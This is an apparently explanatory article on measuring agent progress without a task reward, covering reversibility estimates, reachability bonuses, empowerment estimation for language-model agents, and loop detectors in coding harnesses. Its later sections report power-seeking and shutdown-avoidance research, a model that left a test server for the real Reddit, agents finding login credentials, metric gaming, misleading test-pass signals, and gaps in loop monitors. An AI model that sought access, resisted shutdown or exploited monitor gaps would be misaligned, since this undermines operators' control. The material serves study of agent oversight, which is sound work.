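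The method fails when the environment has no preferred direction in time. In one test, a car rolled about in a valley. With friction, random runs tended to end with the car at rest at the bottom, and *h* was highest there. Without friction, the car kept swinging from side to side, and *h* was almost the same everywhere.

Adding a clock to the vase world caused a different error. *h* rose at every step, whatever the agent did, although most of the jumps for broken vases remained visible. Random noise caused less error than the clock.

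### Useful work can run against the arrow

In these tests, *h* rose mostly because of damage or decay. In another test, an agent watered tomato plants that lost moisture at every step. *h* rose as the plants dried out. Watering a plant, which was the useful work in this test, lowered *h* by an amount that closely matched the moisture the plant gained.

The same would probably happen with code. Random edits would soon break a working program but almost never repair a broken one, so a function trained on them would fall when the agent fixes the date-handling bug. Rahaman and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for lowering *h*, because this encourages it to reach states that are hard to reach by chance. They expect this to work less well when a task requires irreversible steps. Fetcher's task requires such steps, so this reward would penalise it for picking up the key.

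| Change | Effect on *h* with a random reference policy | Is it progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a vase | Rises | Rarely |
| Pushing a box against a wall | Rises | Only if the box belongs there |
| Picking up Fetcher's key | Would rise | Yes |
| Watering a tomato plant | Falls | Yes |
| Repairing a bug | Would probably fall | Yes |

Neither sign is right for the whole table, and scoring the size of the change regardless of sign would reward breaking vases too.

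A different reference policy can reverse which of two states has the higher *h*. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of this work, broken vases come before whole ones, so *h* would be higher for whole vases. The researchers treat this as a distortion and use random behaviour to avoid it.

*TimeRewarder* (2025) makes use of the same effect. It trains a model on videos of experts to estimate how far apart in time two frames are, on a scale from −1 to 1, with negative values for frames in backward order. Because the videos show experts, later frames tend to be closer to completion. But someone has to supply recordings of experts doing the task, so the measurement depends on the task again.

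### Estimating which observation came first

Random runs may never reach the interesting parts of a complex environment, so *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses runs from the agent itself as it learns. A classifier is trained to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. *Learning to Undo* (2025), which reuses this estimate, treats a probability near 1 as a sign that a change is essentially irreversible, and one near 0.5 as a sign that it is reversible.

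Grinsztajn and colleagues proved a link between order and reversibility. Let *φ* be the probability that an agent following its current policy returns to the original state after an action. Let $\bar\phi$ be the probability that, when the original state and the state after the action both occur in a run, the original comes later. Then

$$\bar\phi\ge\frac{\phi}{2}.$$

If $\bar\phi$ is 0.05, for example, the agent has at most a 10% chance of returning.

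Even when $\bar\phi$ is low, a more capable agent might be able to return to the earlier state. Grinsztajn and colleagues give an example from Sokoban in which a push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo. For an agent that chooses among four moves at random, their theory guarantees only that $\bar\phi$ is at least ½ × (¼)¹⁷, or about 3 in 100 billion. A classifier could hardly distinguish a value that low from the value for a permanent change.

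The classifier can also mistake an agent's habit for a constraint of the environment. If a coding agent always reads the failing test before it opens the source file, the order is predictable, even though nothing prevents the agent from going back. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose behaviour keeps changing and stays partly random. An operator monitoring an agent that has finished training may not have such varied runs.

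The estimates worked well for avoiding irreversible steps. A Sokoban agent penalised for such steps learnt to solve all 1,000 levels in the test set. In a pole-balancing task limited to 50,000 steps, the researchers took a random policy and rejected actions with low estimated reversibility. The filtered policy kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely, while two agents trained in the standard way kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

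These results show that the order of events can reveal irreversible changes, but not that such changes are progress. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that an irreversible outcome can be good and that their reward could encourage irreversible steps, but in their experiments they use it only to discourage them.

### Counting the steps between observations

Another approach judges a new observation by how much effort it takes to reach. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, train a network to predict whether two observations are within *k* steps of each other. Pairs recorded at most *k* steps apart serve as examples of "near", and pairs much further apart as examples of "far". During a run, the agent keeps a memory of distinct observations and receives the bonus

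$$b=\alpha(\beta-C).$$

Here *C* is close to 1 if the network classifies the current observation as near something in memory, and close to 0 if not. The constants *α* and *β* set the size of the bonus and the point at which it becomes negative. An observation enters the memory only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. The memory starts empty in each run.

This makes the noisy television much less appealing to the agent, because each new image is only one button press away from the last. Savinov and colleagues saw a similar effect in three-dimensional mazes where the agent could fire a gun. An agent rewarded for prediction error learnt to fire until it ran out of ammunition, while one rewarded for reachability explored. The table shows average results for the version that trained its network on random behaviour beforehand. Each arrival at the goal was worth 10 points.

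| Bonus | Points when the goal was far away | Area covered with no task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 191 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 72 |
| Reachability | 24.7 | 475 |
| Number of new map cells (uses true position) | 54.3 | 796 |

The network measures how many steps separate two observations, but not whether the change between them can be undone. It is trained without regard to which observation came first, so a broken vase counts as near a whole one, even though no number of steps can restore the vase. An agent could also still collect bonuses from a television with unlimited numbered channels if its remote only moved to the next channel, because channel 500 would be hundreds of steps from channel 1 and would count as far away.

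### Lasting changes in software

In a software project, the obvious candidates for lasting change are edited files, tests that used to fail and now pass, and committed records. Shu and colleagues' "re-read churn" detector works much like the fifty-move rule. It flags an agent that reads the same file at least three times within ten actions, unless the agent also writes to that file.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) sets a stricter condition by counting *edit–test cycles*, in which an agent changes a product file and then runs a test. Running the test again doesn't complete another cycle, and edits to tests or temporary files don't count. An agent could still complete cycles indefinitely by adding a comment, running the tests, removing the comment and running them again. Comparing the project with all its earlier versions would expose this loop.

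*Before the First Edit?* (2026) warns that monitoring an agent's editing tool can miss changes made by a script, a copy command or a chain of shell commands. The final version of the project usually doesn't show when a change happened. A harness can avoid both problems by comparing the files' contents before and after every action.

Passing tests are better evidence of progress than edited files, but only because someone has already described part of the task in the tests. They can also mislead. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes agents that followed outdated instructions and ran a test command that found no tests. The test program reported an error, but the agents had passed its output through another command, and the shell reported that command's success. In 19 of 40 such runs by Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, the first check of the repair ran no tests. A progress measure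 that counts any successful test command would have recorded these repairs as verified. The harness should therefore check how many tests ran and whether the agent deleted or weakened any.

### Where lasting change and progress come apart

Destructive changes often last longer than useful ones. If an agent deletes a database with no backup, the loss is permanent, whereas the next edit can undo a repair. Activity across many files is also weak evidence of progress. *TokenEconomizer* tells its judge that a run that keeps failing and is far longer than usual is probably a dead end "even if it touches many files".

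If the state includes a log that gains a line after every action, every action appears irreversible, whatever the agent achieves. The clock in the vase world has the same effect. Leaving the log out of the state fixes this, just as ignoring the counters did for Jolt. Chess doesn't have this problem because pawn moves and captures, which can't be undone, eventually run out.

Version control causes the opposite error by making good work easy to reverse. Git, the most widely used system, stores each committed version of a project, so a single command can undo a committed repair. Grinsztajn and colleagues define an action as reversible if some course of action is certain to restore the earlier state. By that definition, the repair and the deletion of a committed file are both reversible. Including the project's history in the state doesn't help, because undoing a commit normally adds another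 commit to the history. Even a commit that adds a blank line would then count as permanent.

Research may change nothing except the agent's notes. Suppose the date-handling bug could be in any of five files, and the agent rules out four by reading them. It has made a lot of progress, but no product file has changed and no new test passes. *StateHarness* (2026) has agents record such work by adding important findings, test outcomes and rejected assumptions to an event log. An operator can then find the progress by reading the entries, but not by counting them. An agent that rules out four files adds four entries, but so does an agent that writes four times that it will look at the parser next.

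## Empowerment, or how far actions determine what happens next

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures in bits how much an agent's actions can determine the states that follow. Picking up a key lets an agent do something it couldn't do before, whereas writing the same useless note four times changes the state each time but nothing later depends on what the agent wrote. Empowerment has two forms that are easy to confuse. One measures how much influence an agent could have, and the other measures how much it has in practice. Researchers have recently tested the second form on language-model agents.

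### Counting the options in a cell

The definition uses *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells about another. For an action *A* taken in state *s*, and the next state *S′*, it is

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before anyone knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. Empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing actions could give:

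$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*, because the same formula gives the most information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the action is the input and the next state is the output.

If every action has a single certain outcome, the second term is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani show in *Empowerment* (2013) that the formula then reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On the 5×5 grid, suppose the agent has four moves, and moving into a wall leaves it where it is. In the corner (0,0), moving left and moving down both leave it in place, so the four moves lead to only three cells and empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In every non-corner cell, the four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is 2 bits.

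Empowerment can be calculated over sequences of actions to look further ahead. In two steps, the agent can reach six cells from a corner (2.58 bits) and nine from the centre (3.17 bits). Salge and colleagues describe a 10×10 maze where five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high scores tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. If the horizon is too long, the differences disappear. In eight steps, the agent can get from any cell of the 5×5 grid to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits.

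Empowerment gives Fetcher credit for its key without anyone choosing a weight for it. Suppose Fetcher can also try the door at (0,0). At the start of the run, trying it changes nothing, so Fetcher has three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. When Fetcher returns with the key, it can also open the door, so it has four outcomes, or 2 bits. But anything that adds an outcome gets the same credit. If Fetcher could drop what it carries, returning with a useless stone would also raise its score from 1.58 to 2 bits.

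Empowerment, like the other signals, depends on what counts as the state. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent that can push a box has higher empowerment near the box, but only if its sensors register where the box is. They also warn against letting the sensors record the agent's own past actions. If they do, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so every situation gets the highest possible score. On the grid, even an agent walled into a single cell would score 2 bits per step. Treating a language model's whole context as the state causes the same problem, as it does for visitation entropy, because the context includes the model's past actions.

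### A random screen and a remote control

Screen-watcher's random images, a version of the noisy-TV problem, add little to its empowerment. Suppose an agent presses the button half the time and otherwise waits, and each new image has 200 random pixels. Before the action is known, the uncertainty about the next state is 101 bits, 1 for whether the agent presses and an average of 100 for the image. Knowing the action removes only the 1 bit, so the mutual information is 101 − 100 = 1 bit. The random pixels add 100 bits to both terms, which cancel in the subtraction. The agent controls whether the image changes, but not what appears. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term favours a wide variety of future states, and that subtracting the second favours actions with predictable outcomes.

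Empowerment is high when the agent fully controls the screen. If a remote control lets it select any of 1,000 channels in one action, its empowerment is almost 10 bits, about five times that of the best cell on the grid. Similarly, a coding agent that can write any 100 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet to a scratch file has 600 bits of empowerment from that ability, whether or not it can reproduce the bug it is supposed to fix.

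*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this objection with an example. A robot assists a human who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. Empowerment here counts whole paths instead of final states. If the robot blocks every goal but lets the human flip any of seven irrelevant switches, the human has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, which gives 9 bits over three steps. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the human reach any goal, there are only 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment will therefore block the goals and leave the switches free. The gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

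Heitzig and Potham (2026) had the same concern, so in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* they replaced channel capacity with a measure based on the goals a person could attain. That works for their purpose, but the measure requires a list of possible goals, which a task-free signal doesn't have.

### Having options and using them

Channel capacity also has a more basic limitation as a progress signal. It describes the situation an agent is in, not what the agent does there, so an expert and an agent stuck in a loop get the same score if they stand in the same cell. *Effective empowerment* leaves out the maximum and uses the actions the agent actually takes. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, describe the difference as one between having many options and using them. A common version is

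$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_*\mid s_t)}\right].$$

Here *π* is the agent's policy, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with shorter delays more likely. The fraction is the factor by which knowing the action changes the probability of that later state. The average covers all the states the agent encounters.

Strangely, the formula gives a score of 0 to any agent that always takes the same action in a given state. $P(s_*\mid s_t)$ is an average over the actions the agent might take. With only one possible action, it equals $P(s_*\mid s_t,a_t)$, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. All five grid agents follow fixed rules, so they all score 0 if the state includes the key. Leaving the key out of the state raises Fetcher's one-step score to 0.75 bits, because Fetcher then seems to make different choices in the same cells on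 its way out and on its way back.

This problem gets worse as an agent becomes more competent. *Active Inference* (2026) points out that an agent with preferences uses a narrower range of actions, which lowers its actual empowerment. An expert that has one goal and knows the best action in every state scores 0, the same as Oscillator.

Giving the agent different goals in different runs avoids the problem. Suppose an expert starts at the centre of the grid and its goal is equally likely to be the middle of any of the four edges. The goal fixes its first move in each run, but across runs it makes all four moves equally often, and each leads to a different place. Its first move therefore carries 2 bits of information about where it goes next. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent follows a fixed rule for each goal, all the information that passes from its actions to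 its path is about which goal it had. An observer can learn at most log₂ *N* bits about which of *N* equally likely goals the agent is pursuing. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the observer can learn at most 1 bit.

The score therefore depends on the range of goals the evaluator chooses. The evaluator doesn't have to define success, but still has to supply varied tasks.

An agent can also reveal its goal without reaching it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals and controls that work 90% of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal from the path. Swapping the controls, so that each goal leads to the outcome meant for the other, leaves this figure unchanged but reduces the user's success rate from 90% to zero. An agent that reliably does the wrong thing can therefore have as much effective empowerment as one that reliably does the right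 thing.

Random behaviour also scores well if the measurement covers only one step. A random walker at the centre of the grid makes all four moves equally often, so its first move gives 2 bits of information about its position after one step, the same as the expert's. After two steps, the expert's first move still gives 2 bits, but the walker's gives only 1, because its second move is independent of the first. Measuring over more steps therefore helps to distinguish the two.

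Matusch and colleagues used the one-step version to compare agents in three Atari games and Minecraft. They reduced each screen to 8×8 pixels with four brightness levels and counted, over 2.1 billion recorded steps, how often each action led from one screen to another. In Breakout, where nearly every action moves the paddle, the random agent narrowly had the highest empowerment. Across 26 combinations of agent and game, empowerment correlated with task reward at 0.41, compared with 0.54 for the entropy of the screens an agent saw.

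### Estimating empowerment from text

Counting works for small images but not for text, because two descriptions of the same situation are counted as different states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces EELMA, a method that works on recorded text. The method takes an observation, the action that followed, and a later observation from the same run. A pretrained language model turns each into an embedding, and a small network compresses the embeddings to 32 numbers.

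EELMA then trains two estimates by matching. A network learns to pick out the observation that came later from a batch of 256 candidates, most of them from other runs. In one version the network receives only the present observation *o*, and in the other it also receives the action *a*. If adding the action makes the true later observation easier to pick out, the action must have had some influence.

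Let *u* and *v* be the scores that the two versions give to a candidate $o_*$. When training goes well, they approach

$$u=\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o)}{P(o_*)}+C_2(o),\qquad v=\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*)}+C_1(o,a).$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $P(o_*)$, the overall frequency of the later observation, which would be hard to estimate:

$$v-u=\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*\mid o)}+C_1-C_2$$

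Effective empowerment is the average of the logarithm, so the estimate is right if the leftover terms $C_1$ and $C_2$ cancel on average. They aren't guaranteed to cancel when the number of candidates is limited. Each matching exercise gives a lower bound on a true amount of information, but the estimate is the difference between two such bounds, so it can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, although the true value can't.

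The researchers first tested EELMA on two text games in which they could also calculate empowerment by counting. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5×5 grid with boxes in it. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs of different sizes between three rods. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values, where 1 means the same order. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very low empowerment, much lower than one shut in by boxes it could move.

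They then had a language model reword the observations. The typical error of direct counting was now 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13. A second comparison in the paper is less favourable to EELMA. Its average for the Tower of Hanoi with reworded observations was 0.025 bits, while the true average was 0.295. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the comparisons weight the states differently. Asking a language model to estimate empowerment from a written definition and a summary of the runs worked far worse, giving values 10 to 25 times too high.

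Changes that made agents better at the games also raised their empowerment. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered both reward and empowerment, with empowerment falling from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting an agent remember its last three steps instead of none raised its empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

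There is also a theoretical reason to expect a link between empowerment and reward. The paper adapts a theorem by Myers and colleagues, which applies when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi)}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J(\pi)$$

*J* is the agent's average return over randomly chosen reward functions, and *β* measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states and that the agent could reach any of them. Real tasks rarely fit these assumptions. For example, very few of the possible states of a software project count as a repaired bug. *J* also includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it can be large for reasons other than achieving goals.

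### Tests on websites and in customer service

The researchers next applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on a closed server. Agents had to complete tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The tests covered GitLab (a site for software projects), Reddit (a discussion site), an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. The agents ran on three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with 105 to 187 runs for each OpenAI model on each site. To give the estimator more varied data, the researchers added runs with goals written by a language model, but left these out when they calculated reward. EELMA received no goals or rewards as input.

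The paper compares empowerment with discounted reward, which gives more credit for succeeding in fewer steps. On GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages, the rank correlation between the two was 0.83 to 0.94, although the comparison included only four models. GPT-4o had the highest discounted reward on these three sites and also the most empowerment.

The match is much weaker for task success, which ignores the number of steps. Each entry in this table gives the share of runs that succeeded, then the estimated empowerment in bits.

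| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.51 | 12%, 0.38 |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.71 | 17%, 0.39 |
| Shop administration | 9%, 0.36 | 15%, 0.46 | 17%, 0.36 |
| Shop | 16%, 0.50 | 13%, 0.69 | 15%, 0.55 |

Empowerment ranks the three models in a different order than success rate does on all four sites. On Reddit, o3 succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly less empowerment. Some of the differences in success could be due to chance, since each entry has between 5 and 31 successes. Even so, the table gives little reason to pick an agent by its empowerment when success rates are available.

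The second benchmark was τ-bench, in which agents answer customers' requests by calling tools, for example to change a booking. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. On the airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28% to 34% of the time, empowerment rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and discounted reward also rose with size.

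The next table shows rank correlations with discounted reward for empowerment and for simpler measures from the same runs, with results pooled within each benchmark.

| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Visitation entropy | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
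| Share of observations that were new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment has the strongest positive correlation in both columns. Visitation entropy has a negative correlation on τ-bench because the weaker models produced a wider variety of tool calls. These results support measuring control instead of coverage.

The evidence is thin, however. Each point is one model on one site or set of tasks. In both columns, correlations at least this far from zero would appear by chance more than one time in ten if empowerment had no relation to reward. Matusch and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with entropy ahead of empowerment, though they looked only one step ahead and studied agents playing games. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and the three OpenAI models failed at least 82% of the time on every site, so the results may not carry over to agents that usually succeed.

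### High empowerment without success

In the online shop, empowerment and reward had no clear relationship. GPT-4o had the most empowerment there and the fewest successes, 24 in 187 runs compared with 29 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that these tasks depend on reasoning about prices as well as on finding the right pages. All the models already had fairly high empowerment in the shop, so more may not have helped. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but similar situations are common. For example, a coding agent may be able to open, edit and run everything in a project and still misunderstand the bug.

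On the test copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test server for outside web pages. It visited the real Reddit 130 times and Reddit's real help pages 41 times. The researchers call this jailbreaking, but also say the model often confused the copy with the real site. The real websites gave it many more pages to choose between, which raised its estimated empowerment by giving it real control that was unrelated to the task.

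The ranking reversed on the retail tasks in τ-bench, where the smaller models had more empowerment than the larger ones. All three models almost always failed, with success rates of 3% to 7%. The smaller ones often called tools that didn't exist, which produced a variety of error messages. Suppose an agent calls a nonexistent tool named "refund_everything" and the error message repeats that name. The next observation can then be predicted almost perfectly from the action, but not without it. The mutual information between them is therefore high, even though the action changed only the error message.

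Salge and colleagues described this problem for an agent whose sensors record its own actions. A coding agent can cause the same problem by typing nonsense commands, because the command line usually repeats an unknown command in its error message. Removing these echoes from the observations would probably help, but the agent could still cause the problem by writing random text to a file and reading it back.

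The paper concludes that empowerment measures what an agent does to its environment, not whether this advances the task. It recommends using the measure alongside task success. That is reasonable when comparing models, but an operator who can't check success can't tell from the score alone whether the agent's actions advance the task.

### Gaining access raises the score

EELMA began as a safety project, prompted by concern that language-model agents might come to seek power. MATS's *EELMA* (2025), the project's page on one researcher's site, presents it as a way to measure how much power such agents have. To see whether it could detect a gain in power, the researchers changed WebArena's shop administration site so that agents had to find the username and password on another page and type them in, instead of being logged in automatically. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could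 remember its previous step, and in none of 20 runs when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

The estimated empowerment of typing a valid username or password averaged 0.27 bits per run, compared with −0.09 bits for an invalid one. The difference was clear for passwords but smaller for usernames, where it could have been chance. This makes sense because a valid username is useless with the wrong password. EELMA was given no explanation of what a login was, and the benchmark did not reward logging in.

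In this test, logging in was a necessary step towards the goal, so empowerment rose as the agent made progress. It would probably have risen in the same way if the agent had found an administrator's password that it had no permission to use. But repairing the date-handling bug would hardly change what the coding agent can do next. Empowerment is therefore a poor target for training, because it responds strongly to gaining access but weakly to finishing work.

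A more general concern comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour policies that keep the agent's options open. If someone can shut the agent down, these policies usually avoid shutdown, because an agent that has stopped can't reach any other state. The proofs cover optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, and the researchers caution that their results don't prove real systems will seek power.

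Turner and colleagues also explain why they use their own measure of power instead of empowerment. In some environments, empowerment depends on whether it is calculated over an even or odd number of steps. The standard version also covers only the final state, so it leaves out any control the agent has over what happens along the way.

An agent trained to maximise empowerment would seek options for their own sake. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and note that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying. That drive may be useful in a model of an animal, but it is a hazard in software that people need to be able to turn off. They also point out that such an agent won't seek a goal that leaves it with few options. A coding agent that hands over its repair and gives up its access to the project, for example, ends with fewer options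 than one that keeps working.

Increasing one agent's empowerment can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives an example in which a bystander's actions lead to several different futures before an assistant learns to help someone else, but all lead to the same future afterward.

Training on empowerment can still be useful in a limited setting. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), agents that first learnt to seek high-empowerment states in a gridworld needed less experience to learn a navigation task. The EELMA paper calls training language-model agents on its empowerment estimate a promising direction, but warns that it could encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely.

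The case for using empowerment as a warning is stronger. An alarm triggered by sudden rises in empowerment might have flagged Qwen's visits to the real Reddit as well as the logins. Direct tests of power-seeking are still needed, because an agent can gain access for innocent reasons. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put leading language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for behaviour such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown beyond what the task required. They estimated rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model.

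EELMA has practical limits as an alarm. It needs many runs in the same environment before its estimates settle, about half of the full data set in the researchers' tests. It also needs a later observation to score an action, so it would detect a login only after the agent had logged in. Someone who knows the agent's task would then have to decide whether it should have done so.

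## Detecting loops in language-model agents

Estimating empowerment takes many runs, but an operator can look for loops in a single run with a few lines of code. Several harnesses now include such checks. The simplest compare tool calls with each other. More elaborate ones also compare results, longer sequences and the meaning of outputs, or have another language model judge whether the agent is looping. These catch loops that the simple checks miss, but they tend to require more knowledge of the task.

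### Comparing calls and their results

A harness can compare calls quickly by hashing each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint, so that identical calls produce the same fingerprint. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the fingerprints of its last 20 calls and detects a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their existing limits on steps and consecutive reads were too coarse to catch this.

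*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter rule. It reports a loop at step *t* if two identical calls have occurred within *W* steps of each other:

$$\text{loop}\iff \exists\, i<j\le t:\ \mathrm{hash}(a_i)=\mathrm{hash}(a_j)\ \text{ and }\ j-i\le W$$

A single repeat triggers the alarm, so an agent that runs the same test before and after a repair would set it off. The guide's more lenient informal advice is to break the loop only after *k* identical calls.

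Even three identical calls in a row are weak evidence of a loop. On the grid, Direct takes a shortest route to the far corner, but it starts by moving right four times, so a rule that flags three identical moves in a row flags it on its third step. The rule also flags Fetcher on its way to the key, but misses Oscillator, which never makes the same move twice in a row.

Adding the observation to the fingerprint corrects all three errors. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop this way, as a repeat of an earlier call with the same arguments and the same result. Each of Direct's moves leads to a new cell, so none counts as a loop. Oscillator's third step does count, because it moves right and arrives at (1,0), as its first step did.

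| Run | Same call three times in a row | Same call and observation as an earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | False alarm | No alarm |
| Fetcher | False alarm | No alarm |
| Sweeper | No alarm | No alarm |
| Oscillator | Missed | Caught |
| Screen-watcher | Caught | Missed |

The check now misses Screen-watcher, because its images never repeat. It would also miss a looping coding agent whose test output includes timings. The open-source assistant OpenClaw deals with this by leaving durations, process numbers and session numbers out of the comparison, as its guide *Tool-loop detection* explains. *TokenEconomizer* goes further and compares only the first error line of a failing output, after removing numbers, memory addresses and file paths. "Expected 3, got 12" then matches "expected 3, got 4", which may hide an improvement.

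Identical results can also be informative. Suppose the agent fixing the date-handling bug edits the parser, runs the test again and gets the same error. The call and the observation both match an earlier step, but the agent has learnt that its edit didn't work, so counting this step as a repeat can cause a false alarm. A harness could restart the count after every edit, but then it would never flag an agent that alternates between useless edits and the same failing test. An agent that keeps checking a build server while it waits for a build causes a similar false alarm.

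### Longer cycles and current thresholds

A loop may contain several different calls, such as searching, opening a file and running a test. If it contains *p* different calls, the *k*th occurrence of any of them comes (*k* − 1)*p* steps after the first. A rule that looks for *k* occurrences among the last *W* calls can therefore detect the loop only if

$$(k-1)\,p+1\le W.$$

With three occurrences and a window of 20, the rule can detect loops of up to nine different calls. The coding agent Crush has a much narrower rule, defined in *loop_detection.go*, which triggers when a call appears more than five times in the last ten steps. If an agent strictly alternates between two calls, each appears exactly five times in the window, so an agent like Oscillator could run forever without triggering the rule.

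Some harnesses have a separate rule for alternation. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, checks for two action-observation pairs that alternate for at least six cycles. Oscillator completes only four cycles in its eight steps, so this rule would miss it. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, a test that developers apply to recorded runs, counts identical calls anywhere in a run, so the length of the cycle doesn't matter.

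| Software | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* | Same call in the last 20 | 3 |
| OpenHands | Same action and observation | 4, or 3 if the action produces errors |
| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | Consecutive identical calls | 5 for a reminder, 8 failing calls to end the run |
| *loop_detection.go* | Same call in the last 10 steps | More than 5 |
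| DeepEval | Same call anywhere in the run | 3 for mild, 6 for severe |
| OpenClaw | Same call in the last 30 | 10 for a warning, 20 with identical results to block |

The thresholds range from 3 to 20, and neither OpenHands nor OpenClaw gives error rates to support its choice. Lowering the threshold stops real loops sooner but interrupts more healthy runs. OpenClaw leaves its main detector off by default and recommends it for smaller models, because flagship models rarely need it. A separate check, on by default, ends the run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times after the harness has shortened an overfull context.

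An agent can make several tool calls in one turn, which complicates counting repeats. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, counts a call as a repeat only if the model makes it again after receiving the result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, but changing the inputs does.

How a detector combines its findings also matters. DeepEval gives each run a score of 0 (severe), 0.5 or 1 (no problem) for repeated calls, repeated text and functions that call themselves. It then combines them as

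$$0.40\,S_{\text{calls}}+0.35\,S_{\text{text}}+0.25\,S_{\text{functions}}.$$

If an agent makes the same call 600 times and the other two scores are perfect, the total is 0.60. The default pass mark is 0.5, so by this formula the run passes.

### Repeated text inside one output

A model can also get stuck in a loop while writing a single response. It may then never reach its next tool call, so a detector that only compares calls can miss the loop. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in Google's Gemma 4 models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* by asking for long factual lists. Asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41.

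Their detector looks for two patterns. In a *tight loop*, the output ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. In a *soft loop*, at least four consecutive lines are identical after list numbers are removed. The constellation list is a soft loop because its numbering continues while its entries stay the same. On 81 human-labelled outputs, 88% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it found 82% of the loops.

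This check can also flag productive repetition. A table may correctly contain four identical rows, and program code often reuses the same phrases. When Lazaridis and colleagues strongly penalized words already used, one of the models began to invent commands in the programming language Rust instead of repeating real ones.

### Comparing the meaning of outputs

An agent that searches for "Paris weather" and then for "the forecast in Paris" makes two different calls but may get the same information back. A detector can check for this by comparing embeddings. George and colleagues at IBM tested such a detector and three others on their 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, in which a supervisor passed work to a search agent and a stock agent. The runs came from 525 questions, each asked under three sets of instructions.

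The researchers labelled a run as a bad cycle if it hit the framework's limit on repeated steps, or if the agent kept regenerating information it already had. They counted runs with merely redundant steps as healthy, so some of the false alarms below may be runs that wasted effort.

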